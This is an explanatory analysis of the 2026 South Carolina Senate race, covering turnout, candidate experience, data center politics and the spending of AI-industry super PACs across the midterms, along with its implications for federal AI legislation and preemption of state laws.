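*These two voter turnout trends explain what happened across the South* (Fowler and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that high Black turnout and a sharp fall in voting in heavily Republican areas moved results to the left in six Deep South states. In CNN's voter poll, 52 percent of people who voted in South Carolina's Senate race said they had chosen Trump in 2024 and 43 percent said Kamala Harris, a gap of 9 points in a state Trump won by 18. By that measure, changes in who voted account for about 9 points of the 22-point swing, but the estimate is rough because some people misremember or misreport their past votes.

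Most of the rest came from Trump voters who chose Andrews. About 106,000 people, or one in ten Trump voters, did so. Graham would have won if a little under half of them had voted for her instead.

Turnout better explains why the election was close than why Graham lost, since the same voters elected Wilson. Trump's unpopularity is a similarly limited explanation. His approval rating in the state was already slightly negative in May, according to Everett, and in CNN's poll 44 percent of voters approved of him and 55 percent disapproved. Graham won 91 percent of those who approved and 11 percent of those who disapproved. Wilson must have won at least 14 percent of those who disapproved, even if everyone who approved voted for Wilson.

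Still, Trump probably hurt Graham more than he hurt Wilson. She was running because Trump had asked her to, and her main promise was to support him. Wilson had won his nomination over a candidate Trump endorsed, so voters could more easily see him as independent of Trump.

Andrews was campaigning on prices long before Darline Graham became a candidate. In May she attacked a Republican plan to spend $1 billion on security for the White House renovation, which includes Trump's ballroom, and told Everett that voters were "tired of paying higher grocery prices." Reporting on the New York Times/Siena poll listed the cost of living among the central issues. In CNN's poll, people with household incomes under $50,000 backed Andrews by 17 points, while those with higher incomes were almost evenly split. That fits an election about prices, but poorer voters in the state are also more likely to be Black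 and to vote Democratic anyway. High prices should also have hurt Wilson, though perhaps less, because governors have little control over them.

### Graham's inexperience and Andrews's money

Graham's inexperience is the best single explanation for why she did worse than other Republicans. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 51 percent of voters, and 18 percent of Republicans, said she did not have the right experience to be an effective senator. Andrews had never held elected office either, but 54 percent of voters said Andrews had the right experience. Graham's answer on national security in the August debate had given voters a memorable reason to doubt her.

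A few Republicans and former Republicans made it easier for others to cross over. David Beasley, the state's Republican governor in the 1990s and now an independent, endorsed Andrews in the last week of October. Andrews had courted crossover voters. She told Everett in May that she supported term limits and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, and that Democrats needed new leaders.

But inexperience can't fully explain the loss, because the seat was vulnerable before Graham took it. A June poll by Impact Research, a Democratic firm, showed her brother leading Andrews by only 48 percent to 45 percent, and nobody doubted his knowledge of national security. Private polls by partisan firms tend to favor their own party, so this one may have overstated Andrews's support, but it looks fairly reasonable given the actual result.

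Andrews also had far more money. By October 14 her campaign had spent $22.5 million and Graham's $1.3 million. Outside groups made up much of the difference, but their money buys less airtime. In the 60 days before a general election, federal law entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to a television station's lowest advertising rate.

Harrison raised a record sum in 2020 and still lost to Lindsey Graham, which is a good reason not to credit Andrews's fundraising too much. Money probably helped Andrews more than it helped Harrison, because voters already had opinions of Lindsey Graham in 2020 but hardly knew Darline Graham, so Andrews could shape their view of her.

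### Did data centers decide it?

Graham was on the unpopular side of the data center issue. Seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their own community, according to a May Gallup survey cited by Newsweek. The magazine also reported that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million nationally on ads against data centers. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption" and that data centers combined the two, because their builders got tax breaks while voters paid more for power.

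If he is right, polls record some of the anger about data centers as anger about the cost of living, which makes the effect hard to measure. Reported exit poll results divide South Carolina's voters by party, income and opinion of Trump, but not by opinion of data centers. The central issues reported alongside the New York Times/Siena poll were living costs, the economy, foreign wars and the candidates' experience, and did not include data centers.

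Nationally, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters" by Newsweek's scorecard, but this is not very convincing evidence that their stance on AI hurt them. Republicans in general scored much higher than Democrats on support for data centers, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. If most of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too, the figure means little. A useful test would compare boosters and skeptics within the party, in equally competitive districts.

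The county results give a slightly better test. Spartanburg and Colleton, which had two of the state's fiercest data center disputes, both moved toward the Democrats by more than the state as a whole. The extra movement in Spartanburg was about 6.5 points among 120,000 voters, which reduced Graham's margin by about 7,800 votes. In Colleton, it reduced her margin by fewer than 300 votes. Even if data centers caused all of the extra movement in both counties, it would account for less than a tenth of her statewide deficit.

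Local anger around the best-known projects therefore did not decide the election. Opposition to data centers could still have had a larger effect, since Andrews's ads ran across the state and people can dislike data centers without living near one. Spartanburg may also have shifted for other reasons, since neighboring counties are growing and changing too, and Greenville also went from Republican to Democratic.

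Graham probably lost some votes over data centers. The issue may have mattered most as an example of a wider charge that she would do what Trump and his wealthy friends wanted. Her inexperience made that charge easier to believe.

### Did the ads win Graham votes?

Research on political advertising suggests that the AI groups' ads won Graham few votes in the general election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers later compared their choices with those of voters it hadn't contacted. The average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero.

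Party labels are probably the main reason campaign contact has little effect in general elections. By November most people know which party they prefer, and another leaflet doesn't change that. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. But few of their experiments tested television ads.

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied elections from 2000 to 2018. They compared neighboring counties that can be very similar but receive different television stations, so one sees many more ads for a candidate than the other. They also compared changes within counties over time. They found that ads shift votes, mostly by persuading people rather than by getting supporters to turn out. The effects were much larger in races below the presidential level,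 where voters know less about the candidates.

Even so, the effects of ads are modest. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) used a similar method for presidential races and estimated that a fairly large advantage in ads, one standard deviation, improves a candidate's margin by about half a point. An effect four times as large in a Senate race would still be only two points, less than half of what Graham needed.

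Darline Graham also had no advertising advantage. In these studies, the effect of ads depends on how many more one side runs than the other, and Andrews's campaign alone had spent more than $22 million. Akashic lists about $75 million in reported money for the whole race, though this may include spending from before Lindsey Graham's death. The AI groups' reported $4.8 million would be about 6 percent of that total. That money reduced her disadvantage but did not give her a lead.

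Building the Future's ads ran close to Election Day, so their effect had less time to fade. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomly varied when and where about $2 million of television and radio ads for Texas governor Rick Perry ran, and found a strong effect that mostly disappeared within about a week.

Polls show no sign of a boost, however. The table gives results from the two firms that surveyed the race in September and again at the end of October. Both firms generally work for Republicans.

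| Firm | September | First three weeks of October | End of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | Graham +5 | Graham +4 | Graham +3 |
| Trafalgar Group | Graham +1 | Graham +3 | Graham +2 |

These changes are well within the polls' margins of error, and Graham might have fallen further without the ads. But a large effect would probably have shown up in the polls.

The AI money may have mattered more in the close Republican runoff, where neither candidate had the advantage of a party label and many voters had known Graham's name for only six weeks. But American Mission was a minor spender in the runoff, so its money was hardly decisive. If it did help, it helped Republicans nominate a candidate who then lost a seat that other Republicans would probably have held.

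### What would the missing votes have cost?

Suppose the ads had no effect at all. How cheaply would they have had to win votes to reverse the result?

Graham lost by 91,810 votes. To win, she needed either 45,906 Andrews voters to switch to her, since each switch would have narrowed the gap by two, or 91,811 more votes from people who stayed home. Dividing the money by each of these numbers gives the highest price per vote at which it could have won her the race.

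| Money counted | Per Andrews voter who switches | Per new voter for Graham |
|---|---|---|
| $4.8 million, the reported total | $105 | $52 |
| $4.1 million, without the probable crypto money | $89 | $45 |
| $2.5 million, Building the Future only | $55 | $27 |

The last row may be the fairest, because it leaves out money spent on the runoff.

Published estimates of what it costs to persuade a voter are much higher. Steven Levitt (1994) compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, which helps separate the effect of money from the effect of candidate quality. Levitt found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars gained a candidate less than 0.33 percent of the vote. In a House race with 200,000 voters, that is at most 660 votes, or at least $150 each, which is nearly $400 in today's prices.

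At that price, $4.8 million would have switched about 12,000 votes to Graham, cutting her deficit by about 24,000 votes, from 4.5 points to a little over 3. She would have needed over $17 million to win. This is only a rough guide because the estimate is old and comes from smaller races. If Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero applies, no amount of spending would have been enough.

Getting supporters to vote can be cheaper. Donald Green and Alan Gerber (2008) estimated in *Get Out the Vote* that door-to-door canvassing cost about $29 per extra vote, or about $45 today. That is under the $52 in the table, so $4.8 million could in theory have paid for enough votes. But they also estimated that canvassers produce one extra vote for about every 14 people they talk to, so Graham's side would have needed almost 1.3 million conversations. Only about 1.4 million registered voters in the state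 stayed home, and many of them were Democrats. A super PAC that started work in mid-October could not have done this, and television ads are not a substitute because they seem to do little for turnout.

### Did the money cost her votes?

Andrews attacked Graham for supporting data centers and said the industry was paying to elect her. He could have made the first charge without the super PACs, because Graham had said on video that she supported data centers, but the second depended on their money. So even if "Data Center Darline" was a very effective nickname, the money caused only part of the damage done by the attack.

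That part alone could have decided the election only if about 46,000 Andrews voters would have chosen Graham had the AI groups stayed out of the race. That is more than four in ten of the Trump voters who crossed over. A shift that large seems unlikely, given how many other reasons they had to vote for Andrews.

Experiments on disclosure also point to a limited effect. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler showed attack ads to participants and varied what they learned about the sponsor. Ads from an unknown group worked better than the same ads from a candidate, but telling viewers about the group's donors reduced that advantage. A similar reduction would have made the AI groups' ads less useful to Graham, but the money would have hurt her only if voters also held it against her. The study provides little evidence on whether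 they would, because it tested attacks on a candidate, not ads praising one.

There is a better argument that the money backfired. Kalla and Broockman found an exception to their average effect of zero when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and a campaign identifies the voters who would object and tells them about it. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, for example, a group identified supporters of abortion rights and told them that the Republican senator did not share their view. Andrews's campaign had similar material, because most people opposed data centers near their homes, Graham supported building more, and many voters knew little else about her. The super PACs' spending gave Andrews more evidence for the same message, especially once Building the Future joined in.

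A randomized message test could settle how much this mattered. It would show some voters an ad about Graham's position and others the same ad with the industry's spending added, then compare support for her in the two groups. Without such a test, the money's effects in both directions were probably small compared with the 92,000-vote margin, and it isn't clear which was larger.

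## How did AI super PACs do in other 2026 races?

AI super PACs won most of the races they entered in 2026, but lost most of those that were still in doubt by November. They spent about $79 million, roughly nine-tenths of it on primaries and safe seats. Their most expensive race, a House primary in Manhattan, cost $27 million, and a candidate neither side had backed won it. In the competitive general election races they spent money on, Republicans lost eight of the nine that had a result by the next morning, so party explains most of the super PACs' record.

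### How much did they spend?

The $79 million total, which Stan takes from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, covers 68 House and Senate seats. It includes primary and general election spending by AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate. Sledge counted only the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, and found they spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October they had spent another $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

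Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million across 50 races, according to Citation Needed. Public First's Democratic arm had spent $18.49 million by December 1, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and its Republican arm spent $7.88 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Together, the two networks spent about $64 million, which leaves roughly $15 million for smaller AI groups.

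Sledge found that only 5 percent of the money went to contested general election races. The networks were willing to enter close contests, since most of the primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt, but they mostly avoided those between a Republican and a Democrat.

The true share was also somewhat higher by the end. Building the Future's $2.5 million and the other general election sums that White listed on November 4 add up to about $5.8 million, or about 7 percent of the $79 million. Adding American Mission's money for Graham, including what it spent on her runoff, brings the total to about $8 million, or about 10 percent.

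Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores in New York and $5.2 million for Graham, together more than a third of its total. It spent an average of about $500,000 on each of the other 48 candidates. Nearly all its attack spending was against Bores, and none was against Republicans.

The $5.2 million figure is higher than the totals published in election week. It is almost exactly the sum of the widely reported $4.8 million and the $374,286 that American Mission spent on Graham's brother. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that American Mission's share was about $2.7 million, which fits the same sum. The $4.8 million was therefore probably all AI money, with no crypto money in it.

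### What happened in the Bores primary?

Leading the Future opposed Bores, a state assemblyman, for sponsoring a stricter version of New York's RAISE Act. He was running for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. The district is so heavily Democratic that the June 23 primary effectively decided who would win the seat.

The rival network responded by spending even more in support of Bores. Citation Needed's page on Public First lists $13.2 million, and Stan puts the figure at about $15 million. Spending by other groups that favor AI safety rules brought the total on his side to $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). His AI supporters therefore outspent his AI opponents by more than two to one.

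Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Democratic assemblyman, who won with 39 percent of the vote. On election night Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, who lost to Lasher. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. After winning, he promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

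Public First's side did no better. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the left-of-center technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First's side wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion." It spent more than half its election money on that attempt.

Kovacevich thinks Public First, like Leading the Future, was signaling to other politicians, and wanted them to know it would defend anyone who led a push for AI rules. Bores's defeat supports Leading the Future's opposite message, but Lasher's victory weakens it, because legislators could reasonably conclude that they can safely support AI regulation as long as they don't lead the effort.

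It is also unclear who deserves credit for the defeat. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He argued that the backlash against the super PAC's attacks "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat."

This has some merit, since the attacks made a little-known assemblyman nationally famous. But $19 million in supportive advertising would raise most candidates' support, and unknown candidates often gain as voters start paying attention. Some of the supportive spending was a response to the attacks, so the effects of the ads and the attacks are hard to separate.

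With a margin that small, Leading the Future's $8 million could also have been decisive. But Lasher was expected to win, and he had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. The network did not claim credit in public. When Axios asked about Bores's loss, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

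AI may not have been on many voters' minds. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, the firm of Democratic pollster David Shor, in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. It had risen faster than any other issue, but from a low starting point.

### How did they do in the other primaries?

In March, Leading the Future won all three of the Republican House primaries it had entered in Texas and North Carolina, spending at least $500,000 on each. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) said that the three winners were running in Republican seats and were almost certain to reach Congress. The North Carolina winner appears to have been Laurie Buckhout, on whom the network spent $509,000, but she lost the general election in November.

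Accounts differ on how AI super PACs did in the Illinois primaries two weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries had "spent big and lost often," but Fox News reported that Leading the Future counted Illinois among its victories. Both accounts are defensible, because the crypto industry spent much of the losing money, including $10.3 million in a failed attempt to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Senate nomination. Leading the Future's own candidates had mixed results. It spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won.

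Jackson was the network's only losing candidate in CNBC's summer count, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted. By the same count, Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won. Its co-founder Brad Carson said at the time that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by November. Citation Needed lists only 14 races, though its count may leave out the nonprofit's issue advertising.

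In Utah, a critic of AI super PACs and a defender of data centers both won. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who had refused White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticized AI super PACs during his successful campaign for the state Senate. Representative Blake Moore defeated a Republican primary challenger who had tried to make the race about a huge data center project called Stratos. Moore did not oppose the project. He called data centers important to national security and said local communities should have a say in managing water.

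### What happened in the competitive general elections?

The table covers the competitive races with AI money that White could report on the morning of November 4. Some of the groups spent in the primary, when it was harder to judge how competitive the seat would be.

| Race | Group | Spending | Winner | Did the group get the result it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R), including the runoff | Annie Andrews (D) | No |
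| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) | No |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) | No |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) | No |
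| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future network | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Don Davis (D) | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) | Yes |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First network | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) | Yes |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First network | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) | No |
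| Nebraska Senate | Public First network | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) | Yes |

Alliance for a Better Future lost all four of its races. White lists it separately from the two main networks and does not name its donors when reporting the results.

Groups that wanted stronger AI rules got the result they wanted more often in the table, but almost entirely because of which party's candidates they backed or opposed. Republicans lost every race listed except Nebraska's, so groups that spent against a Republican won and groups that spent for one usually lost, whatever their views on AI. Public First, for example, got the result it wanted in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, but lost in Alabama with the Republican it had backed.

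Republicans with heavy financial backing also lost races that had little to do with AI. Elon Musk spent more than $200 million to help Ken Paxton in Texas's Senate race, according to a New York Times analysis that Gioino cites, but Paxton lost. In Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy put an estimated $36 million of his own money into the governor's race and lost. Logan Phillips, who runs the forecasting site Race to the White House, told Gioino that in his model he has long treated outside spending as a poor predictor of results, and that donations from individuals predict them much better. Popular candidates find it easier to raise such donations, so this doesn't show that the donations win elections.

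Four races were still uncalled on November 4: Michigan's 4th District, California's 34th, Arizona's 1st and Montana's 1st. White reported on November 13 that Republican Bill Huizenga, whom crypto groups had supported, lost in Michigan. The Montana race is the most relevant for Leading the Future, because American Mission spent $590,428 backing Republican Aaron Flint.

Crypto and AI groups together spent $92.4 million on competitive general election races, according to White's November 4 count, and about $74 million of that went to the losing side. The $74 million is little guide to how AI groups did, because more than $64 million of it was crypto money spent on Ohio's Senate race. Without Ohio, more of the money went to winners than to losers, mostly because of crypto's $13.5 million in Nebraska.

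### Why can a group win 92 percent of its races and still do badly?

A super PAC's win rate depends heavily on which races it enters. Fairshake, the crypto network whose strategy Leading the Future copied, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White sorted the races by competitiveness and got very different results.

| Fairshake's races | Wins | Win rate |
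|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Both | 84 of 92 | 91% |

White's total differs slightly from Fairshake's, but the two win rates are almost the same. In four-fifths of the races, Fairshake's candidate was likely to win without its help. If Fairshake had also bought a few ads in another 100 such races, its win rate would have risen to 96 percent without changing who sits in Congress. It won one of the four competitive general election races it entered. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost or opposed candidates who won.

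White's *Election results* counts a general election race as competitive only if the Cook Political Report rated it "Toss-up" or "Lean". Graham's race qualifies because it was rated "Lean Republican".

The calculation for Leading the Future is similar. It clearly failed in three of its 50 races (Jackson's, Buckhout's and Graham's), so its win rate was at most 94 percent, and some of the other 47 may also have gone badly. In its two competitive general elections in the table above, its candidates lost both. Two races are far too few to measure its influence, and both candidates were Republicans in a bad year for the party, but the losses show that a 94 percent win rate would mean very little.

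The Bores race shows another weakness of win rates. Citation Needed's *Elections* typically counts a group as successful if a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost. By that rule, Leading the Future succeeded in Manhattan, even though the winner had co-sponsored the bill the group was punishing Bores for.

Public First's side won ten of the 11 primaries in the CNBC count. But about 60 percent of the money that Citation Needed lists for the network, $14.2 million of $23.3 million, went to Bores and Marques, who never reached Congress.

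Spending on safe seats can be worthwhile, because a member from a safe seat has the same vote as one from a swing district and will probably keep it for longer. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the goal may be to have a few friends in Congress, since stopping a bill can be as useful as passing one. That is a reasonable strategy, but a high win rate can't show whether it worked. That depends on what those members do when an AI bill comes up.

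### Did Republicans lose because they favored AI?

Newsweek's scorecard rates members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on their votes and public statements on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. It counted 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as boosters.

Whether this result is remarkable depends on the share of all House Republicans who were boosters, which the article does not give. If 80 percent were, a random draw of 15 House Republicans would include at least 13 boosters about 40 percent of the time, so the result would be unremarkable. If only 60 percent were, that would happen about 3 percent of the time, and the result would be hard to attribute to chance.

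Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers in Newsweek's figures, and Democrats averaged 1.97. The parties were close on the other four topics. So party clearly predicts a member's view of data centers, but it isn't obvious that being a Republican makes someone a booster overall.

The Senate figure is weaker. Newsweek reported that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent," had booster scores. Two of five is 40 percent, and Newsweek seems to have reached 60 by adding Graham. One of the other two, Ashley Hinson, was a House member running for an open Senate seat.

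Candidates in races without super PAC spending by the crypto or AI industries offer a rough test of whether party and district are enough to explain the losses. Citation Needed lists the 20 such candidates who received the most in direct contributions from crypto and AI donors. Fifteen of them reached the general election.

| Candidates with industry donations | Won in November |
|---|---|
| Democrats, all in seats rated Likely or Solid Democratic | 8 of 8 |
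| Republicans in seats rated Likely or Solid Republican | 3 of 3 |
| Republicans in all other seats | 0 of 4 |

Party and the seat's rating predict all of these results. In North Carolina's Senate race, for example, both candidates were on the list. The Republican, Michael Whatley, received $155,000, and the Democrat, Roy Cooper, received $142,176. Cooper won, as forecasters expected.

This test measures donations, which are a poor substitute for views on AI, and it includes no Democrats in close races. It also can't detect a small penalty for supporting data centers, because the ratings may already have reflected one. Still, its results can be explained without an AI backlash. Michigan's result is consistent with that, since Mike Rogers lost even though he had said that the country probably needed a pause on data centers.

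The argument for a separate data center effect is stronger in Ohio. Sherrod Brown made data centers and energy costs a defining issue in his campaign against Senator Jon Husted. Phillips told Gioino that Husted, as lieutenant governor, had been "basically at every single ribbon cutting for data centers across the state." Brown won despite the crypto industry's $64 million, but he was a well-known former senator running in a good year for Democrats.

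The clearest evidence that voters disliked data centers comes from ballot measures, which carry no party labels. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 measures on the same day, according to Stan. These were local votes, often in places that already had a dispute, so they can't show how the whole country felt. The opposition was real where people could vote on the question directly, but how much of it carried over into votes for Congress is much less certain.

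### How did the two sides interpret the results?

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," Stan reported. That fairly describes the result of Leading the Future's largest general election bet, but it is too strong for the whole cycle, since most of the candidates that the network backed in primaries won them and many were running in safe seats. The claim is also somewhat self-serving, because most Republicans whom either side had backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, and Public First's own biggest bet had failed in June.

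Most of Leading the Future's claims of success date from the primaries. In April its co-leader Zac Moffatt told Fox News that "recent success" had allowed the network to expand and support more candidates who understood the need for a national framework. By that standard, a win in a safe seat counts as much as any other. The network can claim those members' support, but in most cases it cannot take credit for their election.

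Leading the Future also spent much less than it had planned. Axios reported in March that the group planned to spend $125 million on the midterms, but its super PACs spent $37.6 million on federal races, less than a third of that. The planned total may have included advertising by its nonprofit and work in the states. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout."

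In October, before Graham's defeat and the other November results, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. By then, the two networks had spent $21.3 million on Bores's race without either getting the victory it wanted, and Altman's colleague Greg Brockman had stopped giving. The networks had also sharply reduced their spending after the primaries. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites.

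## What does the result change for AI law in Congress?

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027, so they will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes. They can't pass an AI law alone, because Republicans can block most bills in the Senate and President Trump can veto any that pass. Annie Andrews's win leaves Democrats with one fewer Republican to persuade, though they would have won the Senate without her seat. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, which remained in force.

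### How large are the new majorities?

Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats by December 2 (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). Three contests were undecided: a recount in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes, and two runoffs in Louisiana on December 12. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called the majority the largest any party had held this century (CBS News, *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*, 2026).

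The Democratic caucus will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026). Democrats needed 51 for control because Vice President JD Vance breaks ties. They would have had 55 even if Darline Graham had won.

Graham's defeat matters more for votes that need more than a simple majority. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The table is based on every member voting and all Democrats voting the same way.

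| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed | Republicans needed if Graham had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 12 |

A Democratic majority can issue subpoenas and, in the Senate, reject the president's nominees without any Republican votes (Soisson, *What does it actually mean to flip Congress?*, 2026). NPR expects investigations of the Trump administration in both chambers (*Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). The election's first effect on AI companies will probably be hearings.

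### What has Andrews promised to do?

Andrews's clearest promises are a two-year national moratorium on new data centers and a right for communities to refuse them. WSOC TV reported the day after the election that these promises now faced their first test.

The moratorium will almost certainly fail that test while Trump is president. It would need his signature, and he has told communities to "let Data Reign." Without his signature, Andrews would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican House members to vote to halt construction. Her term runs until January 2033, though, four years after his ends.

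She will find it easier to block bills than to pass them. Senate leaders often try to save time by asking for unanimous consent to pass a bill, and one senator's objection blocks that request. The leaders can still bring the bill up the slow way, but that takes floor time and usually 60 votes.

Andrews does not appear to have said whether a federal law should override state AI laws. Her support for local control over data centers suggests she might oppose broad preemption, but approving those is a separate question from regulating AI models.

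Her position on campaign finance law also has to be inferred. She refused PAC money and attacked the AI industry's spending on Graham, but neither is a promise to change the law. Under *Citizens United*, Congress can't cap what super PACs spend independently. It could require nonprofits such as Build American AI to name the donors behind their election spending, which would fit her campaign.

### Where does federal preemption stand?

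The White House has tried to act without Congress. Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, has opposed every federal preemption move since the order and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

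The argument is strong but limited. The Constitution makes federal laws supreme over state laws, but an executive order is not a law passed by Congress. An agency can sometimes override state rules, but only with power that Congress has given it. The government can also ask a judge to strike down a state law on other grounds, such as free speech, but it has to win each case separately.

A bipartisan draft from June gives the best idea of what a deal might look like. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). New York's RAISE Act would be an obvious candidate for preemption. A state law about how employers or landlords use AI might survive, depending on how broadly courts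 read "development."

The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). It would extend through fiscal 2035 a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks. That extension gives members who don't care much about AI a reason to support the draft.

The draft's three-year preemption of state AI laws is much shorter than the 10-year ban that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025. But a safety group still thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such critics are mainly concerned with what the federal rules would require while the state rules are suspended.

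The outgoing Congress could still pass preemption. Republicans control both chambers until noon on January 3, and Graham keeps her vote until then. But Republicans have only 53 senators, and will have 52 once Democrat Sherrod Brown takes over a Republican seat in Ohio in mid-December, so they would need seven or eight Democrats to end debate. Few Democrats have a reason to help, since their party can write its own version in January. Republicans could try attaching preemption to a must-pass bill. They considered using the annual defense bill in late 2025, but that effort failed even though they had another year of control ahead of them. Any bill that doesn't pass by January 3 must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

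Views differ on what the new Congress will do. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the threat of a veto to push Democrats toward lighter rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) calls this a chance to address the main concerns about AI without holding back innovation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

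A deal is possible because each party has something to offer. Democrats can refuse to bring up preemption, and Trump can refuse to sign new safeguards, so a law that passes will probably contain some of both. But Democrats can wait longer than the industry can, because without a deal states keep their laws and can pass more of them, which is the outcome Leading the Future was founded to prevent.

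### Why did the Ratepayer Protection Act fail?

Congress came closest to acting on data centers in September 2026, when the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, led the bill, which was meant to keep the cost of grid upgrades off household bills by making data centers and other very large users pay for the upgrades they need.

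The bill then failed twice in the Senate. Ohio Republican Jon Husted asked for unanimous consent to pass it, but an objection blocked the request, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). On September 30, the Senate voted 57 to 43 to take up the bill, three votes short of the 60 needed.

The bill would have required states to consider adopting federal standards for who pays, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). States would have had to start within one year and finish within two, but they could have rejected the standards. Congress has used this approach since the 1970s because states set household electricity rates. The bill would also have put into law parts of Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary agreement with utilities and technology companies.

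Senate Majority Leader John Thune accused Democrats of blocking a sensible bill to deny Republicans a win before the election. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a law requiring data centers to cover their own costs. Schumer was right about the substance, since a state could have complied without changing what anyone pays. Thune's suspicion is also reasonable, because almost every House Democrat had just voted for the same text. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published two days before the vote, also called the bill relatively toothless, and described it as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election.

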